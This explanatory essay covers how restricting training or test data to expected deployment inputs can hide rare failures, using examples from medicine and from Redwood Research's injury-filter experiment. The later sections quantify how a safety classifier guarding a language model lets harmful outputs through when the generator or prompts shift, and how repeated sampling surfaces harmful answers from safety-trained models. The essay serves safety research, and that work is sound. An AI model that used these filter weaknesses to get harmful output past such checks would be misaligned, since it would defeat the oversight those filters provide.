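# Restricting Training Data to Expected Deployment, and the Rare Failures It Can Hide

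## Training data, deployment and rare failures

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so its builders must choose which examples to use. They often use only the cases they expect the model to meet in deployment. This restriction, which can apply to training or test data, appears in quite different fields.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to filter the output of a text generator that continued short stories. The filter had to reject continuations in which a character gets hurt. Its first training set contained only fan-fiction excerpts with continuations by that generator. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes health systems moving towards a similar approach, training predictive models on their own patients in the hope of a better fit to local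 practice and the local population.

Restricting training data makes sense if a filter will only ever receive one generator's text, because examples from elsewhere take effort to label and prepare the filter for inputs it will never receive. But developers replace generators, patients move between hospitals, and people type things nobody planned for. A model with restricted training has not been trained on such inputs, and a test limited to the expected cases will not show how it handles them. Whether restriction makes a system safer depends on how much it improves performance on expected inputs, how much it worsens performance on others, and how often those others arrive.

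### Distributions, support and shift

The training distribution is the process or population that the training examples come from, including how often each kind of example appears. The deployment distribution is the same thing for the inputs a system receives in use. Two hospitals that both treat children can therefore have different deployment distributions if one treats ten times as many.

The support of a distribution is the set of cases it can produce at all, however rarely. This definition needs refining for continuous quantities, since any exact value may have probability zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.

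Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. A story filter that starts receiving text from a new generator undergoes roughly this kind of shift, because a broken arm still counts as an injury regardless of which generator wrote the text. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. Hospital data can show both shifts at once. *Prediction across healthcare settings* examined predictions of which emergency patients a hospital will admit. It found that some useful predictors, such as the involvement of particular staff members, were specific to one hospital, so similar records could lead to admission in one place and discharge in another.

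A change of frequencies within the support is usually the milder problem, because the developer already has relevant examples and can give them more weight. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates this case from the harder ones. In one of its examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia records may help if Maryland just has more of the people whom the model already found difficult, but if it has demographic groups that hardly occur in West Virginia, the developer has to collect data on them.

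The problem is worse for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia show that the training distribution leaves the relation between input and label undefined there, so any values would be consistent with it, and more samples from it would not determine which are right. A model will still return an answer for such an input, but the answer depends on how the model extrapolates, without evidence from that region. Chen and Xia bound the error across this gap by pairing training inputs with nearby deployment inputs, assuming that the model's output and the measure of error change only gradually from one input to the next. This is a strong assumption where a small change of wording turns a harmless sentence into a harmful one.

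A rare failure is a serious error so infrequent that ordinary sampling seldom shows it. If each input independently causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of showing a failure. A deployment of a million inputs would contain about a hundred failures.

Tests can therefore miss failures even without distribution shift. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They treat this difference in scale as a cause of missed failures separate from shift. Ziegler and colleagues draw the same distinction. The distinction matters because a larger sample from the same distribution helps with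 scale but cannot include cases that the distribution never produces.

### What a language model "would produce"

For a hospital, the expected cases have a rough boundary, such as adults who have heart surgery there. For a language model, the notion of support is almost useless. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a function called softmax converts the network's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero. Every token therefore has positive probability, and so does every finite text that the generation rules allow, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*. This means the support of a story generator technically includes texts it would almost never write, such as the tax code.

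Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why models spread probability this way. The training penalty for an observed word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model can avoid very large penalties by giving every word a little probability. They therefore describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution.

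Developers often exclude the least likely words when they generate text. One method keeps only the k most likely words at each step. Another, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a third drops every word whose probability is below a fixed threshold. Truncation makes some strings impossible to generate, but the setting determines which ones. After the words "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 allows no other continuation, while a threshold of 0.0003 allows others. If a filter is trained on text from a tightly truncated generator and someone later loosens the setting, the filter can therefore encounter strings that previously had zero probability.

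Without truncation, "what the generator would produce" is definite only once a probability threshold or sample size is specified. The effective support is the set of cases above that threshold, or the set likely enough to appear in a sample of that size. The two definitions are closely related, since cases with probability far below 1/n rarely appear among n samples. In 10,000 samples, a case with probability 1 in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing, and a case with probability 1 in a million has about a 1% chance.

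Theoretical computer scientists use another version of effective support. In *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity*, Narayanan and Tětek (2022) remove the least likely items until the removed ones total a chosen probability ε, then count what remains. They do this because an arbitrarily small change to a distribution can enormously enlarge its exact support. This version is convenient for a filter because ε is the share of the generator's output that falls outside the effective support, as long as the generator and its settings stay the same.

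A probability threshold has to apply to a kind of case rather than a single string. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Nobody would expect to see that exact sentence in any sample, though the sample may consist entirely of sentences like it, so a threshold on individual strings would exclude nearly all ordinary output. Wu and colleagues, who study whether models can reach correct answers to mathematical and other questions, add up the probability of all the correct answers to a question before they apply a threshold. The developer of a story filter might similarly add up the probability of all continuations that imply an injury without mentioning one.

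A model that rarely gives harmful answers when sampled once per request can give them to many more requests when sampled repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and over 10,000 draws even a tiny false-alarm rate would inflate these percentages, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values. Still, a developer who checked one answer per request would conclude that Llama handles nearly all the requests without producing harmful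 text, when checking 10,000 would turn up harmful text for most of them. At a million queries a day, a harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance per query occurs once a day on average.

### Restricted training and restricted testing

Developers can restrict the data they train on, the data they test on, or both. Training on restricted data produces a different model, which makes different errors, whereas restricting the test data changes only which of the model's errors the tests reveal.

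A study of coronavirus antibody tests isolates the effect of sample choice on test scores. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured several tests on blood samples from 856 residents of one German county. They compared each test with a laboratory assay of whether the blood could neutralise the virus. Then they dropped the 241 samples with intermediate values on that assay, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives, and recalculated the scores. Every test scored higher, although the tests themselves had not changed. Sensitivity, the share of true positives that a test catches, rose by about 2 percentage points for one Roche test and by about 7 for another, which reached 100%. It rose by 9 points for the team's own test and by nearly 10 for a test from the company YHLO. The higher scores were close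 to those the manufacturers had published.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein and illustrate it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares infected hospital patients with visitors to an orthopaedic clinic, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity (the share of uninfected people it correctly clears). In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms has a bacterial infection, the doctor would conclude from the hospital study that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. Using the population figures, the chance is 50%, a much weaker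 reason to prescribe antibiotics.

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it. That is also a restriction, and a reasonable one. The antibody scores were inaccurate because the trimmed sample was narrower than the population actually tested.

Machine-learning practice tends to combine the two kinds of restriction without anyone deciding to. A developer normally collects one body of data, sets aside a random part for testing and trains on the rest. If the developer restricted the data before splitting it, the test data is restricted in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that good results on such a held-out test support claims only about average performance on future data from the training distribution. They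 also trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and found that models with equivalent held-out scores could behave quite differently on tests outside that distribution. Performance outside the training distribution can therefore improve or worsen greatly while the held-out score stays the same.

### How the failure rates add up

Suppose a developer has chosen an effective support and divides all deployment inputs into those inside it and those outside. Let e be the share outside, r_in the failure rate on inputs inside, and r_out the failure rate on inputs outside. The overall failure rate R is then

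R = (1 − e) r_in + e r_out.

This is a weighted average and holds for any model. It helps keep track of what a developer has measured. A test restricted to the chosen support estimates r_in and gives no information about e or r_out.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. One input in a thousand falls outside the support, so e = 0.1%. Restricting the training data lowers the failure rate inside the support from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but raises the failure rate outside it from 5% to 20%.

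| Per million deployment inputs | Broad training | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 999,000 inputs inside | about 200 | about 100 |
| Failures among the 1,000 inputs outside | 50 | 200 |
| All failures | about 250 | about 300 |

The developer's own test shows failures falling by half, but the true rate has risen by a fifth, from about 2.5 to about 3.0 in 10,000. This rise would be hard to detect even with an unrestricted test, because a random sample of 10,000 deployment inputs would contain, on average, ten from outside the support and either 2.5 or 3 failures in total.

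The same restriction would be a good idea if outside inputs were scarcer. It lowers the overall rate when the gain inside, weighted by 1 − e, exceeds the loss outside, weighted by e. If the failure rate inside falls by a and the failure rate outside rises by b, the two effects balance at

e = a / (a + b).

With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.15, the break-even share is about 0.067%, or one input in 1,500. At e = 0.01%, well below that share, restriction cuts the overall failure rate from about 2.05 to 1.2 in 10,000.

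The break-even share is small here because failures inside the support were already rare, which left little room for improvement. Even if training had removed all of them, with the same rise in failures outside, it would have lowered the overall failure rate only if fewer than about 0.13% of inputs came from outside. When a system fails often on expected inputs, restriction can lower its overall failure rate even with a much larger share of inputs from outside.

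The formula also makes the boundary and e look more fixed than they are. The developer chooses the boundary, and widening the effective support lowers e and changes both failure rates. The value of e can also jump suddenly when someone replaces the generator or a hospital opens a new ward.

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. A garbled string that gets past a story filter may harm nobody, whereas a patient with a disease the hospital has hardly ever treated may suffer badly from a wrong prediction. Expected harm per input needs a cost for each term:

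H = (1 − e) r_in c_in + e r_out c_out,

where c_in and c_out are the average costs of a failure inside and outside the support. If a failure outside costs ten times as much as one inside, the break-even share in the example drops from one input in 1,500 to one in 15,000. If it costs a tenth as much, restriction reduces expected harm until about one input in 150 comes from outside.

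## Why narrower training data can reduce errors

As the break-even calculation assumed, restricting the training data can lower the failure rate on expected inputs. There are three reasons for this. A simple model cannot fit every kind of case, so it fits the expected kinds better when it is trained only on those. A fixed labeling budget covers more examples of each kind when there are fewer kinds. Data from elsewhere may also have labels that would be wrong where the model will be deployed.

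### A model too simple to fit every case

Suppose the correct output for an input x is x², but the model can only fit a straight line. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, because no slope and intercept match the curve exactly. In deployment, x is spread evenly over [0,1]. The developer can train on that range alone or on [0,2], with plenty of noise-free examples either way.

The line with the smallest mean squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and it passes through the point of averages. On [0,1], the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance of x and x² is therefore 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, the variance of x is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the slope is 1. On [0,2], the same averages are 1, 4/3 and 2, which gives a covariance of 2/3, a variance of 1/3 and a slope of 2. Squaring the gap between each line and x², then averaging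 over each half of the range, gives these errors:

| Training range | Fitted line | Mean squared error on [0,1] | Mean squared error on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1] | y = x − 1/6 | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| [0,2] | y = 2x − 2/3 | 16/180 | 16/180 |

On the expected range, the narrow line's error is a sixteenth of the broad line's, but on [1,2] it is about 15 times the broad line's. If a share e of deployment inputs falls in [1,2], the narrow line's overall error is (1 + 240e)/180, which is lower than the broad line's error of 16/180 as long as e is below 1/16.

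The share of inputs from [1,2] at which restriction stops helping depends on how the developer scores errors. If a failure is any output more than 0.2 away from the truth, the narrow line never fails on [0,1] and fails on about 97% of [1,2], while the broad line fails on about 63% of each half. Restriction then gives fewer failures until about two-thirds of deployment inputs come from [1,2]. If only errors above 0.7 count, the broad line never fails, but the narrow line still fails on about 61% of [1,2]. In that case restriction has no benefit, and even a small share of inputs from [1,2] makes it worse than training on the broad range.

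A quadratic model does not have this trade-off. It can reproduce x² exactly from examples on either range, so adding [1,2] to the training data does not increase its error on [0,1].

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, prove a version of this for many tasks at once. Their model multiplies an input vector by a matrix of rank r, which means it can hold at most r independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. The data come from k tasks. Each task follows one such pattern, and the tasks' inputs are distinct enough for a model to separate them perfectly. If the data contain ρ independent patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest mean squared error the model can reach is

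σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_ρ + noise.

The model keeps the r strongest patterns, and each pattern it leaves out adds to its error. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often its task occurs in the training data. If the tasks have unrelated outputs and differ only in frequency, a model that is one pattern short will drop the rarest task. Removing irrelevant tasks from the data could make room for it. Once r reaches ρ, the total number of patterns, the model leaves none out and the extra tasks do no harm.

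### Weighting examples instead of dropping them

Leaving out the examples in [1,2] is the same as giving them a weight of zero. A developer can instead keep them but weight them less than the others. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out which weights are best under covariate shift.

Let p(x) be the density of training inputs and q(x) the density of deployment inputs. The importance weight of an example is q(x)/p(x), so an input twice as common in deployment as in training counts double. If L(x) is the model's loss on input x (a numerical penalty for its error), the weighted average over the training distribution is

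∫ [q(x)/p(x)] L(x) p(x) dx = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx.

The p(x) cancels, leaving the average loss in deployment. Shimodaira showed that these weights are best for a misspecified model when the sample is very large, while equal weights are best for a correctly specified model. With moderate samples, the best weights are in between.

Weighting the training data can reduce the straight line's error further. Suppose 1/16 of deployment inputs fall in [1,2], the share at which the narrow and broad lines have equal error. To match deployment, a developer with training data spread evenly over [0,2] would give each example in [0,1] a weight of 15/8 and each example in [1,2] a weight of 1/8. The resulting line, roughly y = 1.49x − 0.38, has a deployment error of about 9.3/180, compared with 16/180 for each of the other two. For this model, restricting broad data to [0,1] is therefore the best use of it only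 when no deployment inputs come from [1,2].

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to finite samples for correctly specified models. It shows that no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. The error shrinks in proportion to T/n, where n is the number of training examples and T is the trace of I_q I_p⁻¹. The Fisher information matrices I_p and I_q measure how much an average training input and an average deployment input, respectively, reveal about the model's parameters.

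For a quadratic model trained on noisy examples from [0,1], T is 3 if deployment covers the same range and 255 if it covers [1,2]. Even though the model has the right form, it needs 85 times as many examples to be equally accurate on [1,2], because small errors in the fitted curve grow outside the training range. Its accuracy there also depends on the true function staying quadratic beyond 1, which examples from [0,1] cannot confirm.

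Weighting fails where p(x) = 0, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) divides by zero and there are no training examples to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that if part of deployment lies outside the training support, the weighted training loss is lower than the true deployment loss for every possible model, provided that the loss on each example is above zero, as it is for standard classification losses. In the line example, a developer with data only from [0,1] would compute a weighted error of 15/16 × 1/180, or about 0.005. The true error is about 0.089, 17 times as large.

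Their remedy needs a small labelled sample from deployment. They split it into examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't, use the first group to estimate weights, and add the second to the training set. In one demonstration, a classifier trained on points from two squares had to classify points from four, with one labelled example from each square. In one arrangement of the squares, ordinary weighting failed completely, while the new method worked. It worked because the developer had an example from each missing square, which a restricted dataset does not contain.

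A small p(x) also causes problems. If a kind of input makes up 1 in 10,000 training examples and 1 in 10 deployment inputs, its weight is 1,000. A training set of 10,000 would contain about one such example, which would carry about a tenth of the total weight, and any oddity in it would distort the model. Statisticians limit this by making the weights less extreme. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the ratio to a power below one, which makes the results more stable but the correction less complete. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another method, which divides q(x) by a blend of q(x) and p(x) so that no weight can exceed a fixed limit. This second ratio stays finite even where p(x) is zero, but there are still no training examples there to weight.

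Neural networks raise a different problem, because the effect of weighting some examples more heavily can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with relative weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed which images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random starting point.

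The likely explanation is that the straight line has to misclassify some examples, so the weights affect which ones, whereas a network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the network's final boundary then depends on where the examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that a broad family of weighting methods gives such networks nearly the same result as ordinary training.

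The effect of weighting examples does not always vanish. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of it, but dropout, another common technique, did not. When the language model BERT was trained on a paraphrase dataset, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Removing examples also had a lasting effect where reducing their weight did not. Networks trained on fewer cat images classified more images as dogs. A developer who restricts the data should therefore not expect to undo the change later by weighting the remaining examples.

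### More labels for each kind of case

If a developer can afford n labels and spreads them evenly over K kinds of case, each kind gets n/K labels. How much this harms performance depends on how much examples of one kind improve the model's performance on the others.

The quadratic model is one extreme, because every noisy example helps to estimate the same three coefficients, wherever it lies. T is 3 for deployment on [0,1] whether the n training examples come from [0,1] or from [0,2], so spreading them over the wider range doesn't increase the error from limited data. At the other extreme, the kinds have nothing in common and the model needs separate parameters for each. The error from limited data is then roughly proportional to K/n, where K is the number of kinds, so covering ten kinds instead of one multiplies it by about ten.

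The labeling budget matters most for rare cases. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 labels, and one story in 200 contains an injury that the text only implies. If the team labels only stories from the expected source, it gets about 50 examples of implied injury. If it splits the labels evenly among five sources, only about 10 of the examples come from the expected one. The other 40 may be nearly as useful if their sources describe injuries in much the same way, but otherwise the filter has far less to learn from.

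Languages are a convenient test of this argument because researchers can count them and control how much text each one gets. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies models that rewrite informal spelling in standard form. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% when the training set grew with each added language, and by about 52% when the total amount of data was fixed. The larger drop fits the budget argument, since each language had less text. But most of the decline remained when the data grew, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole cause. The paper attributes the remaining decline to using one fixed-size model for more languages, but does not separate the possible mechanisms.

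### Conflicting answers

Extra data are sometimes incorrect for the deployment setting, a case the first two reasons for restriction do not cover. Suppose similar patients stay four days in the hospital where a model will be used and six days in another, because the two have different discharge policies. If half the training records come from each hospital and nothing in a record identifies which, the prediction with the lowest squared error is five days. That is a day too long for the first hospital, and using a larger model or more records in the same proportions would not correct it.

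In general, suppose the correct answer in deployment is a, the other source gives b, and a share s of the training examples of this input come from the other source. The best prediction on the combined data is (1 − s)a + sb, and its squared error in deployment is s²(a − b)², which grows as the other source contributes a larger share. Importance weights based on inputs do not help, because the two hospitals may have the same mix of patients. A developer can drop the conflicting records or add a field that names the hospital. With that field, a sufficiently flexible model can learn both answers, but learning both uses more of its capacity.

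Mohri and colleagues expect the same problem in language models, where a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. To look for such contradictions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they matched documents to exam questions in four subjects and had another model judge whether the documents supported or refuted the correct answer. Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by more than ten to one in every subject, with averages of 2.03 and 0.14 respectively in astronomy. General knowledge may be a favourable case, though, since most writers agree on the capital of France, whereas hospitals can disagree about whom to admit without either being mistaken.

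Another experiment by Mohri and colleagues shows that a model can avoid a conflict between two kinds of training data when it can tell them apart. They added web documents with the words in random order to the training data, using twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. After enough training, a model with 330 million parameters predicted ordinary text better than one trained without the shuffled documents, apparently because it could still learn from them which words tend to occur together. A few words are usually enough to reveal whether a document is shuffled, so the model can treat the two kinds differently. The advantage disappeared at the first word of a document, where the model has no earlier words to use as evidence. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger models to change this.

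### Whether large models still pay for broad data

Limited capacity is the only reason for restricting training data that should weaken as models grow. Making a model larger does not provide more labels, and it does not resolve cases where the input gives no clue which of two answers applies.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, separate capacity from data in a formula based on several hundred training runs. For a model with N parameters trained on K languages, with D examples of text (counted in tokens) per language, the loss on each language is approximately

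L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of size or data removes, and A, B and the exponents come from fitting the formula to the runs. The middle term is the cost of limited capacity. It rises with the number of languages, since φ is 0.11, and shrinks as the model grows. The last term is the cost of limited data, which a larger N leaves unchanged. Because ψ is slightly negative, at −0.04, each language needs somewhat less text of its own when others are present.

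They estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the loss on each one constant by using 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data. Each language then gets about 68% as much text as before, compared with 25% if the total stayed fixed. Sharing between languages therefore reduces the extra parameters and data needed, but does not eliminate the need for them.

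Work from 2026 supports the idea that added capacity can offset most of the harm from broader training data. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, using the same amount of text for each of the original 12. In an ordinary network, the extra languages raised the average loss on those 12 by 0.0796. In a network with 32 experts, the most they tried, the increase was 0.0135, or 83% smaller. Experts are alternative blocks of parameters, only one of which processes each token. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read text as images. With the data per language fixed, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, and a larger model more than made up for the drop.

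Theory also suggests that the capacity a model needs should grow slowly as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a perfect multilingual representation, the space needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Real models in its experiments still showed a penalty for covering more languages, so training does not reliably find such an efficient arrangement.

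Results on filtering web text seem to conflict at first. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Throughout training, a model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions than with the full sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the full sample, given enough passes over it. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which draws on more than 500 models, reports that training on web documents chosen to resemble the test questions gave the same accuracy as training on unfiltered text, with about a fifth of the computation.

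In the 2025 experiments, documents were plentiful and computation was scarce, so every irrelevant document took the place of a useful one. The labelling-budget argument applies here, with computing time in place of labels. Mohri and colleagues, by contrast, kept the pool of text small and let the computation grow, so a filter mainly threw away text that the model could have used. They still expect filtering to matter when computation is limited. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered training would overtake a standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. In the 2025 study, the best filter also kept more text as computation increased, from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³.

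Narrow selection had a drawback in that study too. A model trained on documents chosen to match HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scored 61.5% on that test but only 28.7% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. Matching the documents to MMLU instead raised the MMLU score to 53.0%, and matching them to ten tests together gave 48.9% on MMLU and 59.9% on HellaSwag. For this model, the broader target kept most of the benefit of narrow selection.

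Broader training can make a model worse on particular cases even when its average performance is unchanged. Dag and colleagues expanded a 50-language model to 200 languages. With 1.92 times the original computation, the average loss on the first 50 languages returned to its old level, but the loss on 32 of them was still higher than before. With 2.32 times the original computation, none of the 50 had a higher loss than before.

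## Training a filter on one generator's outputs

In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began training the story filter that Ziegler and colleagues later described. The team started with text from the generator, then added thousands of examples without considering whether the generator would ever write them.

The fictional injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. *Redwood Research's current project*, which the organisation's Buck Shlegeris wrote in September 2021, describes two goals. The first was that nobody could find a story opening that the filtered generator had a noticeable chance of continuing with an injury to a character. The second was that readers comparing filtered with unfiltered text would prefer the filtered version about half the time, so that the filter could not succeed by making the stories worse.

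### The generator, the classifier and the stories

The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. It received three sentences of a story, called the prompt, and wrote one more, called the completion. A classifier with 304 million parameters, based on DeBERTa, took both as input and scored how likely the completion was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the program discarded the completion and drew another, a procedure called rejection sampling. After 100 rejections, it stopped and printed nothing.

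The team took its prompts from a 300-gigabyte archive of the website fanfiction.net and paid contractors to label the completions. A completion counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or if it showed that an injury in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. These rules were hard to apply to some fan fiction characters. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so the labelers had to ask whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator did.

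Because injuries are rare in ordinary stories, the team picked training prompts that were likely to lead to one. For example, the word "sliced" suggested an injury if the passage mentioned a sword and not bread. About 10% of the 166,210 training snippets (prompts with their completions) contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of unselected snippets. The team also repeated injurious snippets up to five times during training. The first training set held only one generator's text, but with a much larger share of injuries than would be expected in deployment.

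A mistake made the generator's range narrower than the team intended. Its extra training used only the first part of the archive in alphabetical order, which was mostly stories about a teenage spy called Alex Rider. When a character in a prompt had to give his name, the generator wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the team kept the generator despite this flaw because all the data it had collected so far used that generator's completions. He accepted that the main test might therefore cover only particular kinds of injury.

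### A very low acceptance threshold

The program accepted a completion only if the classifier's score was below a threshold, which ranged from 0.17% to 0.21% depending on the version of the classifier. These scores were not reliable probabilities, and Shlegeris described an early version of the classifier as extremely uncalibrated.

The team looked for the lowest threshold that left the stories about as good as before. Contractors compared a filtered and an unfiltered completion of the same prompt and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A 50% win rate for filtered completions would mean that filtering had not lowered quality, and the team required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%. It then tested its choice on 5,000 prompts. Filtered completions scored 49.3% with the first classifier and 49.4% with the last, plus or minus about 0.7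 percentage points. If the program found no acceptable completion in 100 attempts, that prompt counted as a loss.

Quality held up even though the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless completions. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the program could try again after a rejection. Filan contrasted this with Go, where few moves are good, and Ziegler agreed that caution would probably reduce quality more in a task like that. The choice of prompts also helped. As Shlegeris had pointed out, most random story excerpts are nowhere near a fight, and a strict filter does little to lower the quality of their completions. The filter rejected every completion for a few prompts. Several of these prompts ended as a character was falling or under attack, but one was a recipe for a magic potion.

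### From missed injuries to failed outputs

For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. They found injuries in 2,447 snippets. The first classifier accepted two of these, a false negative rate of about 0.08%.

Someone who reads the filtered stories needs to know something else, namely what share of the accepted completions contain an injury. That share also depends on how often the generator writes injuries and how many harmless completions the filter lets through. Let p be the share of the generator's completions that contain an injury, f the false negative rate, and q the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless completions that the filter rejects. Out of all completions, a share pf are injurious and accepted, and a share (1 − p)(1 − q) are harmless and accepted.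 The failure rate among accepted outputs is then

pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

For the first classifier, p was about 2.4% and q was 25.5%. The numerator is about 0.00002 and the denominator about 0.727, which gives about 2.8 failures in 100,000 outputs, compared with about 2,400 without the filter.

Now suppose the prompts are all battle scenes, or someone installs a much more violent generator, so p rises. The table shows the result if f and q stay the same.

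| Completions with an injury before filtering | Accepted outputs with an injury |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.8% |

Before filtering, the odds that a completion contains an injury are p to 1 − p. The filter multiplies these odds by f / (1 − q), which here is about 1/900. Odds of 1 to 40 become about 1 to 36,000, but odds of 99 to 1 become roughly 1 to 9, so nearly a tenth of the accepted outputs are failures. The same classifier, with the same error rates, can therefore be very safe behind one generator and unsafe behind another. In practice the second case would probably be worse than the table shows, because a new generator might describe injuries in ways that were missing from the classifier's training data, which would raise f as well as p.

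More attempts do not solve this, because every accepted completion has passed the same imperfect check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in programming. They had language models write solutions until one passed a problem's standard tests, then ran more thorough tests on the solutions that had passed. Weaker models, which write more wrong solutions overall, also had more wrong solutions among those that passed. Some of them could not match a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The standard tests were fixed in advance and had no training data, so a mismatch between training and deployment cannot explain why their performance depended on the generator.

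### Prompts that take many attempts

The formula uses one value of p for all prompts, but p varies from prompt to prompt. The program prints one completion per prompt, however many attempts it takes. A breakfast scene may need one attempt, while a prompt that ends with a sword in mid-swing may need twenty, which gives the classifier twenty chances to make a mistake.

The test set did not reflect this. If the team had counted injuries among the accepted test completions, breakfast scenes would have had too much influence and sword fights too little, because the classifier accepts most completions of breakfast scenes and rejects most completions of sword fights.

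An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 99% of prompts are calm and 1% are fights, and that an injury occurs in 1.5% of completions for calm prompts and 90% for fights. The overall injury rate is about 2.4%, as in the real test. The formula, with the first classifier's f and q, gives 2.7 failures per 100,000 outputs. Working out the rate separately for each kind of prompt gives 1.7 per 100,000 for calm prompts and 978 for fights. Averaged over all prompts, the true rate is about 11 per 100,000, four times what the formula gave.

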